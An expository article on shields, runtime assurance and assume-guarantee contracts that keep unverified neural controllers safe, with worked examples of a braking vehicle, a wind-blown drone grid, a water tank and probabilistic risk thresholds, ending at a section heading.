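# Shields, Runtime Assurance and Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Unverified Learned Components

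## Why put a checked wrapper around an unverified learned component

A learned component is a trained policy, controller or perception network whose behaviour nobody has proved correct. Examples include a neural network that flies a drone and one that estimates, from camera images, how far an aircraft has strayed from the centre line of a runway. Training stores the component's behaviour in thousands or millions of numerical weights, so an engineer cannot find the rule about keeping clear of obstacles by reading the code.

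Where a mistake could injure someone, engineers can verify the component, which means proving mathematically that it meets a stated requirement on every input the requirement covers. Alternatively, they can leave it unverified and put a wrapper around it, a smaller mechanism that limits the component's effects and is simple enough to check. This second practice is called runtime assurance because the monitoring and intervention happen while the system operates. The case for it rests largely on the limits of current verification methods.

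### Proving a network correct

Much of the difficulty of verifying a neural network comes from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a simple non-linear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each node in a network computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and then applies a non-linear function, very often a ReLU. If we knew in advance which ReLUs would return zero, the whole network would reduce to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But that depends on the input, and a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

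Verifying a neural network does not always take as long as the worst case. Katz and colleagues built a solver that could disregard many of the ReLUs during its search, and used it to prove several properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property was that the network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated tools had only handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

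Nine years later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as an open problem. Their competition includes far larger networks, up to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But most of the questions for image networks concern local robustness, which means that the label of one particular picture stays the same under every change to the pixels up to some tiny amount. Even this takes a lot of computation to prove. One benchmark uses six classifiers for images 32 pixels square, which their developers trained specifically to make such proofs feasible. With 1,000 seconds per question, the winning tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, including 14.33% of those for the worst of the six networks. That network labels 85.37% of its test pictures correctly,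 and the proofs cover 60.28% of them.

A proof of local robustness also covers only one picture and very similar ones, so it does not establish what happens on the next picture the camera takes. Direct verification looks better for small networks with few inputs. Ladner and colleagues include control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of a few thousand parameters, where the tools must answer a safety question for the entire range of states. A designer whose network is that small may not need a wrapper.

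Images add a difficulty that faster computers would not remove. A proof about all inputs needs a description of those inputs. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers, each with a known range, so the ranges provide that description. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is an array of 196,608 numbers, and Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, point out that not every such array is a valid picture of the real world. No formula separates the arrays that a camera on an aircraft's wing could produce from the rest. No one has an equation that gives the image for a particular aircraft position and time of day, either. Researchers have substituted generative networks and other approximations for this equation, but their conclusions are then only as accurate as the approximation.

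It is also unclear what requirements a learned component's output should meet. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduces a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, describes writing a formal specification for a perception component as "extremely difficult, if not impossible". This is partly because the harm an error causes depends on where the machine is. Chakraborty and Bansal give the example of a fast drone, for which the same wrong prediction can be catastrophic near a wall and harmless in an empty hallway.

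It therefore makes sense to state the requirement for the whole system in its environment. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) expresses this in the notation of formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. The classical task is to show M ⊨ P, meaning that a system M satisfies a property P. When M interacts with its environment, verifiers often add a specification E of that environment, which makes the proof's assumptions explicit. M can then be a whole car, including its vision network, and P can be a requirement such as avoiding collisions. A wrapper removes the need for a proof about the network's weights, but it still requires E and P, and neither is easy to write. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists environment modelling and formal specification among five main challenges for the field.

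### A vehicle and an obstacle

Suppose a vehicle is moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a fixed obstacle. It can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and its controller picks a new command every 0.1 s.

The state of a system is information that is enough to predict what can happen next. For the vehicle, this is the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. An action is a choice open to the controller in a given state, here an acceleration a between −8 and +3 m/s². The environment model describes mathematically how the world responds to actions. For the vehicle, basic physics gives a speed of v + at and a remaining distance of d − vt − ½at² after t seconds of constant acceleration, as long as the vehicle has not stopped.

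A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. "Accelerate while the obstacle is more than 60 m away, otherwise brake" is a policy, and so is a large network that takes d and v as inputs and outputs a command. When a policy runs in the world, each action changes the state from which the policy picks the next action. This circuit is called the closed loop. In the taxiing aircraft that Chakraborty and Bansal study, a network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. The resulting movement changes the next image, so an early error affects which images the network receives later.

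In many environments, the same action can have different outcomes. A Markov decision process (MDP) models this with a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid with a south-west wind. When commanded to go north from one particular cell, the drone moves north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it north-east into a building. MDPs are also the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error. The MDP then includes a reward for each step, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

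Requirements on the closed loop are of two kinds, safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank whose level must never fall below one litre. Any violation of a safety property can be detected from a finite recording of the system's behaviour, whatever happens afterwards. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a drone reaching its destination. No finite recording can show a violation, because the drone might still arrive later. Adding a 30-minute deadline turns this requirement into a safety property, because an observer can tell after 30 minutes whether the drone has missed it. Wrappers mainly enforce safety properties. These don't guarantee that a system is useful, since a vehicle that never moves satisfies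 "no collision".

Braking at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s, the vehicle takes 20/8 = 2.5 s to stop. Its speed falls evenly from 20 to 0, so it averages 10 m/s and covers 25 m. For any speed v, the stopping distance is v²/(2 × 8), or v²/16 metres.

Suppose the obstacle is 24 m away. If the vehicle brakes fully from this instant, its speed at the obstacle follows from v² = 400 − 2 × 8 × 24 = 16, so it hits the obstacle 2 s later at 4 m/s. Any weaker braking makes the impact harder. The collision is already unavoidable, but an alarm that triggers on contact would not go off until the vehicle hits the obstacle.

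The safe set is the set of states from which some available choice of actions keeps the system out of bad states forever. For the vehicle, it consists of the states with d ≥ v²/16, if stopping right at the obstacle does not count as a collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) derives a region of the same shape for a car approaching a wall and distinguishes it from the larger set of states that break no rule at present. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is only in the larger set. The largest achievable safe set is called the viability kernel in that paper and the winning region in work based on game theory. A wrapper that tests only for collisions would act too late, so it has to test for departure from the safe set. It must also test a little early, because at 20 m/s the vehicle covers 2 m between decisions.

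### Four mechanisms and one form of theorem

Engineers compute a shield from an environment model and a specification. At run time, the shield allows or replaces each action the policy proposes. For the vehicle, it would allow any command after which braking can still prevent a collision, and replace any other command with braking.

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simpler baseline controller that engineers trust. The vehicle's baseline controller only needs to brake, and a decision module hands it control while there is still room to stop.

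A safety filter replaces a proposed command with the nearest command that keeps the system in the safe set. If the network outputs an acceleration of +3 m/s² but only accelerations of −2 m/s² or below keep the vehicle in the safe set, the filter sends −2 m/s².

An assume-guarantee contract specifies the conditions a component may rely on and what it guarantees under those conditions. For example, a contract for a neural network that estimates distance from camera images might state that the estimate is within 1 m of the true distance in daylight with a clean lens. A designer can then prove the vehicle safe for every estimate within that error bound.

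Unlike the three wrappers, the contract does not intervene, but all four rely on a small part that people can check, a model of the surroundings, and a theorem that no violation occurs if the model holds. A wrapper's theorem covers every output the learned component could produce, while the contract's theorem covers only outputs within the stated bound and does not establish that the network respects that bound.

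An example in *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) shows how small the checked part can be. A traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road may coordinate with other lights and adjust to queues, the time of day and the weather, until it is too complex to verify. Yet there are only three critical rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. A shield for these rules can be built without considering traffic optimisation, and it works for any controller installed later. Hobbs and colleagues make the general point that the safety proof does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and nobody has to repeat it when that controller changes. This is probably the biggest attraction for networks that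 developers keep retraining.

The model can be much simpler than the world. Könighofer and colleagues leave out whatever is irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature or the drone's delivery address. Alshiekh and colleagues require only that a coarse model be conservative, meaning it allows every course of events the real environment can produce.

The guarantee depends heavily on that requirement, however. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver 6 m/s² where the model has 8. The vehicle now needs 33 m to stop, so a wrapper that starts braking 25 m from the obstacle lets the vehicle hit it at 10 m/s, even though the proof contains no mistake. The measured state can also be wrong. If the distance d comes from a camera network, the wrapper calculates correctly from an unverified number. Könighofer and colleagues concede that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an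 object correctly, and contracts for perception are meant to fill this gap. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should increase confidence in safety but does not excuse engineers from first having some confidence in the main controller.

### Origins

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1987, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published their theory of supervisory control, in which a high-level controller can disable certain actions of the controllers below it. Control engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. Bloem and colleagues introduced shield synthesis in 2015 for hardware designs too complex to verify. Alshiekh and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning in a 2017 preprint, which became a conference paper in 2018. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related scheme that relies on a theorem prover, and published it in 2018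 as well.

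## Shields that rule out every violation

The strictest shields prevent every violation, even those that are very unlikely under the environment model. Designers do the hard calculation in advance, and at run time the shield works much like a lookup table of permitted actions. For reinforcement learning, Alshiekh and colleagues turn the safety specification and the environment model into a two-player game, then work backwards from the bad states to find the states where the game is already lost.

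### From a rule to a game

One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learned controller opens and closes the inflow valve to keep energy use down. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

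Designers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so the formula

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps. An algorithm translates the formulas into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state at each step according to what has just happened. It enters an error state as soon as the behaviour breaks a rule. For the valve rule, the automaton's state records how recently the valve changed, so a requirement about the past becomes a condition on the present state.

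A second automaton models the environment by listing, for each water level and valve setting, the levels that can come next. Pairing the states of the two automata gives a combined system, which has 602 states for the tank.

The combined system defines a game between two players. One player, called the system, picks the actions, and the other, called the environment, picks everything the model leaves open, such as how much water flows out in a given second. The system wins if play never reaches an error state. The environment may choose the worst outcome on every turn, regardless of its probability, so a gust of wind that occurs once in a million flights counts as much as one that occurs on every flight.

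### Marking the dangerous states on a small grid

Könighofer and colleagues explain the next step with their delivery drone, and a smaller version of their grid is easy to work through by hand. Columns 1 to 5 run from west to east, and rows A, B, C and so on run from south to north. A building fills cells 5A, 5B and 5C, and all other cells are open air. At each step the drone tries to fly one cell north or one cell east, and the environment player decides whether a south-west wind turns that move into a diagonal one to the north-east. From 3A, the command "north" therefore leads to 3B or 4B, and "east" leads to 4A or 4B.

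The set of dangerous states starts as the three building cells. Each round adds every cell from which both commands could put the drone into a cell already in the set.

In the first round, 4A joins the set because "north" could lead to 5B and "east" leads to 5A or 5B. Cell 4B also joins, since "north" could lead to 5C. Cell 4C stays out because "north" leads to 4D or 5D, both above the building. In the second round, 3A joins even though it does not touch the building, because "north" could lead to 4B and "east" leads to 4A or 4B, both now in the set. The third round adds nothing, since the drone can still go north from 3B to 3C or 4C, and from 2A to 2B or 3B. The set is now a fixpoint, meaning that repeating the step does not change it. The cells outside the set form the safe set.

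The shield then permits a command only if every outcome of that command lies in the safe set:

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | north, east | north, east | north, east | north | building |
| B | north, east | north, east | north | dangerous | building |
| A | north, east | north | dangerous | dangerous | building |

At 2A the shield blocks "east" because once the drone is in 3A, no command can rule out a crash. The shield does this even though the building is three columns away and the earliest possible crash is three moves away.

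In symbols, let U be the set of bad states and δ(s, a, e) the state that follows when the system plays a in state s and the environment plays e. The calculation is

D₀ = U,

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : for every a there is an e with δ(s, a, e) ∈ Dᵢ}.

Because there are finitely many states, this process must stop at some set D. The safe set W contains all other states. The shield permits action a in state s exactly when δ(s, a, e) ∈ W for every e.

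For the tank, the calculation produces limits that are not in the specification. The shield stops the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out, so the level can reach 99 litres from 93 but 100 from 94. When the level runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because it can fall by 3 litres during three seconds with the valve closed.

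The running time grows only linearly with the size of the game graph, but the graph can become too large because each additional variable multiplies the number of states. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but they expect real applications to need far more.

### Why checking one step is enough

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields have two properties, correctness and minimum interference. A shield is correct if every run the learner, shield and environment can produce together satisfies the specification, and if the shield always leaves at least one action available. It interferes minimally if it forbids only actions that could endanger safety.

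The correctness proof is by induction and assumes that the system starts in the safe set. Every state in that set has at least one action whose outcomes all stay in the set, because otherwise the backward calculation would have marked the state as dangerous. The shield permits only such actions, so the next state is also in the safe set. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the system never leaves the set.

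The shield checks only the current state and the next action, but it guarantees safety at every future step because the computationally demanding reasoning about the future was done when the safe set was computed. The automaton's state records anything relevant about the past, such as the seconds since the valve last moved. Permitted actions don't weaken the guarantee, so the drone is as safe after a thousand of them as it was at the start. This isn't true of shields that accept a small risk at each step, because the risk accumulates.

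To show that the shield interferes as little as possible, suppose it forbids action a. The environment player in the game can then force a violation after a. Consider an environment where every outcome the model allows is equally likely. Because a safety violation takes only finitely many steps, a violation after a has a probability above zero in this environment, whatever the learner does afterwards. Designers who know only the model cannot rule out this environment, so any shield that permitted a would fail in at least one environment consistent with what they know.

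The interference is therefore minimal only relative to the model. If the wind never actually blows in column 3, the shield still blocks "east" at 2A, and the drone takes an unnecessary detour. A coarser model is easier to write but makes the shield block more actions.

If the real environment does something the model excludes, the shield permits every action from then on. The system only has to be correct in environments that match the model, so the game counts any play that departs from the model as a win for the system. Even a small error in the model can therefore remove the protection altogether.

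Bloem and colleagues faced a different question about interference, because their original shields corrected hardware outputs and involved no learner. In their traffic-light example, suppose the farm road has green and the controller then outputs green for both roads. The shield can correct this to red for both, or to green for the farm road only. Each correction fits a different guess about the controller's actual state, and a wrong guess could cause many needless corrections later. Their shield tracks both possibilities and narrows them down as more outputs arrive. If the next output is green for the highway alone, only the guess "red for both" fits, because the lights may not switch directly from one road to the other.

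After a violation, the shield may deviate from the controller for at most k consecutive steps, where k is set in advance. If a second violation occurs during those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the rules but no longer tries to stay close to the controller's outputs.

### Restricting the choice or replacing it

A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield acts after the policy has chosen, passing on a safe action unchanged and replacing an unsafe one.

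Pre-shielding lets the policy choose among the safe actions, but the learning algorithm must handle a changing list of actions. Versions of several common algorithms can do this, including deep Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a policy in small steps. Post-shielding does not require this, so it also works on a finished policy whose developers never considered a shield.

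During training, however, the designer must decide which action gets the reward when the shield replaces one. Suppose the drone's policy proposes "east" at 2A, the shield substitutes "north", and the environment returns a reward of 1 for flying north. Alshiekh and colleagues always use that reward to update the estimate for "north" and offer two options for "east". The designer can penalize "east", so that the policy learns to avoid it without ever trying it. Or the designer can assign the reward of 1 to "east" as well, which gives the policy no reason to stop proposing it. They point out that the shield has to stay active after training under either option, because even the penalty does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

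To reduce disruption, the agent can also submit a ranked list of actions. The shield executes the first safe one and chooses an action outside the list only if every action on it is unsafe. The agent can then learn about several actions in a single step.

Many learning algorithms are proven to converge to an optimal policy on any fixed Markov decision process. Alshiekh and colleagues show that these algorithms still converge with a shield, because the environment and the shield together can be treated as a new Markov decision process. They converge to the best policy under the shield, which may collect less reward than the best policy without it.

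Two conditions apply. The replacement rule must not change over time, though it may involve fixed probabilities, and the learner must be able to observe the shield's internal state. In the tank example, if the learner observed the water level but not how long the valve had been open, the shield would accept an action at one moment and replace the same action at another, with no observable reason for the difference. The second condition is unnecessary for simple rules such as "never enter a building cell", provided that the model's state can be determined from the current observation.

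Shielding is little used in reinforcement learning, although its theory is well studied. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this mainly to a lack of accessible software that connects shield computation to standard training frameworks. Without such software, developers need expertise in formal methods and a lot of engineering effort. Pranger and Könighofer's tool, Tempest, computes shields from models written in the formal language PRISM, and they know of no other tool that does so for probabilistic environments. Until recently, Tempest ran mainly from the command line, and users had to parse its output tables themselves. A new library, TempestPy, makes it available in Python through the interface that common training frameworks use. The library supports pre-shields and post-shields, and it can treat other agents as opponents to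 provide worst-case guarantees.

The user still supplies the model and a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. Pranger and Könighofer generate models automatically only for a family of small grid environments. An error in the translation function would have the same effect as a faulty sensor, because the shield would look up its answer for the wrong state.

### Learning with a shield

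Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on four simulated tasks. In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. In a 15-by-9 grid, it had to avoid a second robot that circled the centre. Building the two shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds on a desktop computer. Only the unshielded learners received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.

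In the larger grid, only agents that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals found the best path. The other agents found a worse one.

The other tasks were learning to drive a car around a block, playing the video game Seaquest and controlling the water tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score. The policy's only input was the screen, but the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. A real submarine would have to measure them. On the water tank, both shielded and unshielded learners reached an optimal policy, but the shielded learners did so much sooner.

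Könighofer and colleagues repeated the comparison with a drone that delivers packages while a second drone flies nearby. They modelled the second drone as an opponent that tries to collide, so the guarantee holds however that drone behaves. They used Tempest to compute a pre-shield, trained agents with a version of PPO that accepts lists of permitted actions, and averaged the results of five runs of roughly 120,000 steps. The shielded agents never violated safety, while the chart of accumulated violations for the unshielded agents has a scale up to 1,500. Both groups ended with a similar reward, but the shielded agents reached it much faster, probably because the shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone.

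An absolute guarantee can also reduce performance. In a second demonstration, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone all the way around the buildings, and it earned less reward than drones under shields that allowed a little risk.

All of these are small simulated worlds in which the designers had an accurate model. Shields may also slow learning, since an agent that never sees an unsafe state has less to generalise from. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate published comparisons from the wider literature on safe reinforcement learning. They found that many were biased towards the safe method, for instance by giving it easier starting positions or tuning only its settings. When they corrected for this, almost all the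 claimed improvements disappeared.

### Agents that come to depend on the wrapper

If a wrapper corrects every mistake during training, the agent may never learn to avoid mistakes. Hamilton and colleagues investigated this by training 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups, and testing every final policy 100 times with and without its wrapper. Their wrappers were Simplex designs and safety filters, which, like a post-shield, replace actions during training.

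The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s, under a speed limit that tightened with proximity. In some set-ups the agent received a small penalty whenever the wrapper intervened. For PPO agents trained with one of the Simplex designs, the average rates of successful docking were:

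| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with wrapper | Success without wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | no | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | no | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | yes | 89% | 92% |

On the pendulum, the same comparison showed no dependence. Even within one set-up, whether an agent became dependent varied with the random seed used in training. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a wrapper always carries a risk of dependence, and that penalizing interventions reduces that risk.

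Success rates can hide an agent's dependence on the wrapper. With a different Simplex design on 2D docking, unpenalised agents learned to dock but relied on the wrapper to keep them within the speed limits. They docked in 85% of tests with the wrapper and 83% without it, but without it they broke the speed limits on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average test. Without the wrapper, penalised agents docked slightly more often and broke the limits on about one step per test.

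Alshiekh and colleagues measured something different from Hamilton and colleagues, which explains the apparent conflict between their results. Alshiekh and colleagues, whose best agents received no penalty, left the shield on, and an agent that keeps its shield loses little by proposing unsafe actions. Hamilton and colleagues measured how well agents performed after the wrapper was removed, and found that the most consistent training method used no wrapper and only penalised violations. They recommend a wrapper with penalties where training has to be safe, as on real hardware. Developers who intend to keep the wrapper permanently have less reason to worry about dependence, although a policy that depends on its wrapper is worse off if the wrapper's model is wrong.

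Researchers disagree more directly about how to credit replaced actions. Könighofer and colleagues advise assigning the reward to the action the shield chose. Hamilton and colleagues tried a similar method, recording the wrapper's action in place of the agent's, and it stopped PPO agents from improving in almost all their experiments. Agents trained this way kept the pendulum upright for all 200 steps with the wrapper, which intervened about 28 times, but for only 65 steps on average without it. In 2D docking with the second Simplex design, they never docked, and the wrapper intervened on nearly every step. PPO learns from its current policy's actions, so replacing them with the wrapper's may disrupt the method itself. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that the corrections left too little exploration near the safety limits. The drone experiments avoid the issue because, with a pre-shield, the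 action the agent chooses is always the one carried out.

A policy can benefit from its wrapper. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy chooses both a control command and how long to wait before the next one, to communicate less often. Disabling the wrapper and its associated penalty cut the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart that balances a pole. The policy could wait longer with the wrapper partly because the wrapper would step in if something went wrong. The experiment removed the override and the penalty together, so it does not separate their effects.

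### Safe but useless

In the grid above, the drone has to move at every step. Suppose it can also hover, and the wind cannot disturb it while it hovers. Then no open cell is dangerous, because the drone can avoid the building forever by hovering. The shield now permits much more, including hovering next to the base and never delivering anything.

A shield cannot enforce "the drone eventually reaches its destination" by blocking actions, because this is a liveness property. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) defines a liveness property as one that every finite sequence of events can be extended to satisfy.

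A shield must decide after a finite number of steps, and however long the drone has hovered by then, it could still reach its destination. A shield that blocks hovering at some point enforces a deadline, which is stricter than the original requirement, but without such a block the drone may hover forever. Forbidding the hover command from the start does not help much, because a drone that can turn around could fly in circles instead.

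Other enforcement mechanisms have more freedom than a shield. Bloem and colleagues describe earlier mechanisms that halt a program, insert or suppress actions, or hold actions back until they are known to be safe. A controller for traffic lights or a drone in flight has to produce an output at every step, so its shield cannot halt the system or wait for more information.

A shield can keep progress possible. A drone whose battery runs out halfway to its destination can never arrive, so the shield can treat every state with too little charge to finish the trip as a bad state. Könighofer and colleagues note that this ensures liveness under certain assumptions about the agent, one of which is that it occasionally takes a random action. If a route to the destination always remains open, such an agent will eventually find it by chance. This assumption suits training better than deployment, where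 developers usually turn random exploration off.

Without such an assumption, the wrapper must steer the policy to ensure progress. *Follow the STARs* (2025) presents a post-shield for ω-regular specifications, a large class that includes liveness properties. It uses strategy templates, which are compact descriptions of infinitely many winning strategies. A template marks where in the transition graph progress must happen, and the shield uses the history so far to check whether the policy is making that progress. Because the policies are probabilistic, the shield can shift their choices gradually, and the designer can tune how strongly it interferes.

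### Stating the assumptions behind progress

Progress usually depends on some cooperation from the environment. A drone cannot deliver a package if the wind blows it back every time. Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a fragment of LTL that makes designers write such conditions down. A GR(1) specification has the form

(θᵉ ∧ Gρᵉ ∧ ⋀ᵢ GF Jᵢᵉ) → (θˢ ∧ Gρˢ ∧ ⋀ⱼ GF Jⱼˢ).

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment (e), and the right side the guarantees of the system (s). On each side, θ describes the start, ρ gives rules for every step, and each GF J is a liveness condition requiring J to be true infinitely often. Computing a controller from a GR(1) specification takes polynomial time, whereas doing so from full LTL can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length.

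*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a pump in a mine. When the water is high, the pump must run at the next step, but when there is methane, it must be off at the next step because running it could cause an explosion. These rules conflict if high water and methane occur together, so the specification assumes that they never do.

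They then add a liveness requirement that high water always eventually clears. The software reports that no controller can guarantee this, because methane could stay forever and keep the pump off. The designers must then assume that methane-free periods of two steps, long enough to clear the water, keep recurring. A hand-written controller might depend on the same assumption without anyone noticing.

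A shield built this way keeps the system in states from which some strategy can still meet the liveness requirements, but Georgescu and colleagues state that it does not enforce those requirements. A policy that never clears the water, even when it has the opportunity, could pass every check the shield makes.

The second part of their method handles assumptions that fail during operation. A monitor checks events against the assumptions. If methane and high water occur together, violating an assumption, the monitor pauses the agent, and a learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. Another program then checks whether any controller can still meet the guarantees. If none can, it produces an environment strategy that would violate the guarantees, and the learning program uses this strategy to weaken them too. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping when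 the water is high only if there is no methane.

They prove that the repaired specification fits the observed events, that some controller can meet it, and that both its assumptions and its guarantees are equal to or weaker than the old ones. The repair therefore restores a valid guarantee partly by guaranteeing less. After the repair, a mine can still flood during a long methane leak, but the flood no longer violates the pumping rule.

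Georgescu and colleagues trained agents under the original assumptions and tested them in environments that broke those assumptions. For the mine, they used ten training runs of 200,000 steps. Agents with the adaptive shield satisfied the repaired guarantees in every test and earned an average reward of −765. A fixed controller built from the repaired specification also satisfied the guarantees in every test but earned only −1,018. An agent with a fixed shield earned slightly more than the adaptive one, −747, but did not satisfy the guarantees in any test.

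In a modified version of Seaquest, oxygen began to run out twice as fast once it reached a certain level. The adaptive shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen in every test, while a shield with the old oxygen model failed every time. The repaired specification kept this safety rule but dropped some requirements to reach divers, which were no longer compatible with it. The average reward fell from about 225 in training to 59 in the tests, compared with 76 for a shield that had the repaired specification from the start.

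The repair can begin only after an assumption has failed, and Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantees may not hold at that moment. A simulation can easily be paused during the repair, but a drone in a gust cannot wait for a program to rewrite its specification. The repair loop can also become slow for large specifications, and it needs an environment that can be divided into a finite number of states.

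## Shields that tolerate a small probability of harm

A classical shield prevents every violation, so it can exist only where some choice of actions is safe against everything the model allows. Many machines have no such choice. Könighofer and colleagues point to sensors and actuators, which seldom fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. A model without failures is too optimistic, but one that lets the environment player cause a failure at every step is too pessimistic to be useful, because the backward calculation can then mark every state as dangerous. A delivery drone also cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies very erratically. In such cases, designers can give each failure a probability in an MDP and set a small threshold for acceptable risk, such as 0.01.

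The specification usually needs a time limit too. Suppose every step carries a 0.1% chance of a fatal sensor failure, whatever the policy does. The chance of a crash is about 2% over 20 steps and 63% over 1,000 steps, and it approaches certainty as the number of steps grows. A risk threshold for unlimited operation would therefore be almost as strict as a ban on all risk. Könighofer and colleagues often limit the calculation to a horizon of h steps, which might be the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

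### Judging an action by the least risk still achievable

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) introduced shields based on probabilities. They used formal verification to calculate the risk of critical decisions in the safety-relevant part of an MDP, and left performance to reinforcement learning. In experiments on Pac-Man and a case study with service robots, learning with a shield took orders of magnitude fewer episodes than learning without one.

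These shields rely on the least achievable risk of a state, which is the probability of reaching a bad state if every later action is the safest one available. Write Vₕ(s) for this risk over the next h steps. It is 1 in a bad state at every horizon, and V₀(s) is 0 in all other states. For longer horizons,

Qₕ(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · Vₕ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′,

Vₕ(s) = the smallest Qₕ(s, a) over all actions a,

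where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Qₕ(s, a) is thus the least risk still achievable after action a. The running time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

In the small grid with the building in column 5, suppose the south-west wind blows with probability 0.05 at each step. At 4B, "north" leads to a crash with probability 0.05 and "east" always does, so the least risk of a crash is 0.05. At 3A, "north" leads to 4B with probability 0.05 and otherwise to 3B, where the drone can stay safe. The least risk at 3A is therefore 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. At 2A, "east" leads to 3A with probability 0.95 and otherwise to 3B, so the least risk after choosing "east" is 0.95 × 0.0025, or about 0.0024. The classical shield blocks "east" at 2A, even though a drone that took it and then flew as safely as possible would crash only about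 once in 420 attempts.

A threshold shield allows an action if the least risk achievable after it is no higher than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.03, it allows "east" at 2A. At 3A it allows "north" but blocks "east", after which the least achievable risk is about 0.095. If the wind then carries the drone from 3A to 4B, no action there meets the threshold. Könighofer and colleagues note that designers need a fallback for such states, such as braking, landing or allowing only the safest action.

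The δ-shield, from a 2020 version of the work by Jansen and colleagues, compares an action's risk with that of the safest alternative in the same state. It allows action a if δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s), where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, it blocks any action whose risk is more than twice the lowest achievable risk. An additive variant limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio.

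The δ-shield's formula includes neither the risk threshold nor the mission as a whole, so the shield can be too strict or too permissive. At 2A, "north" carries no risk, so V is 0 and the δ-shield blocks "east" for every δ above 0, even if the specification accepts a risk of 0.2. In another state, suppose the safest action has a risk of 0.1, a second action has a risk of 0.15, and the risk threshold is 0.1. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the second action because half of its risk is less than the safest action's risk, but choosing it even once breaks the specification. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for every δ and every risk threshold strictly between 0 and 1, errors of both kinds occur in some MDP.

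### How permitted risks add up

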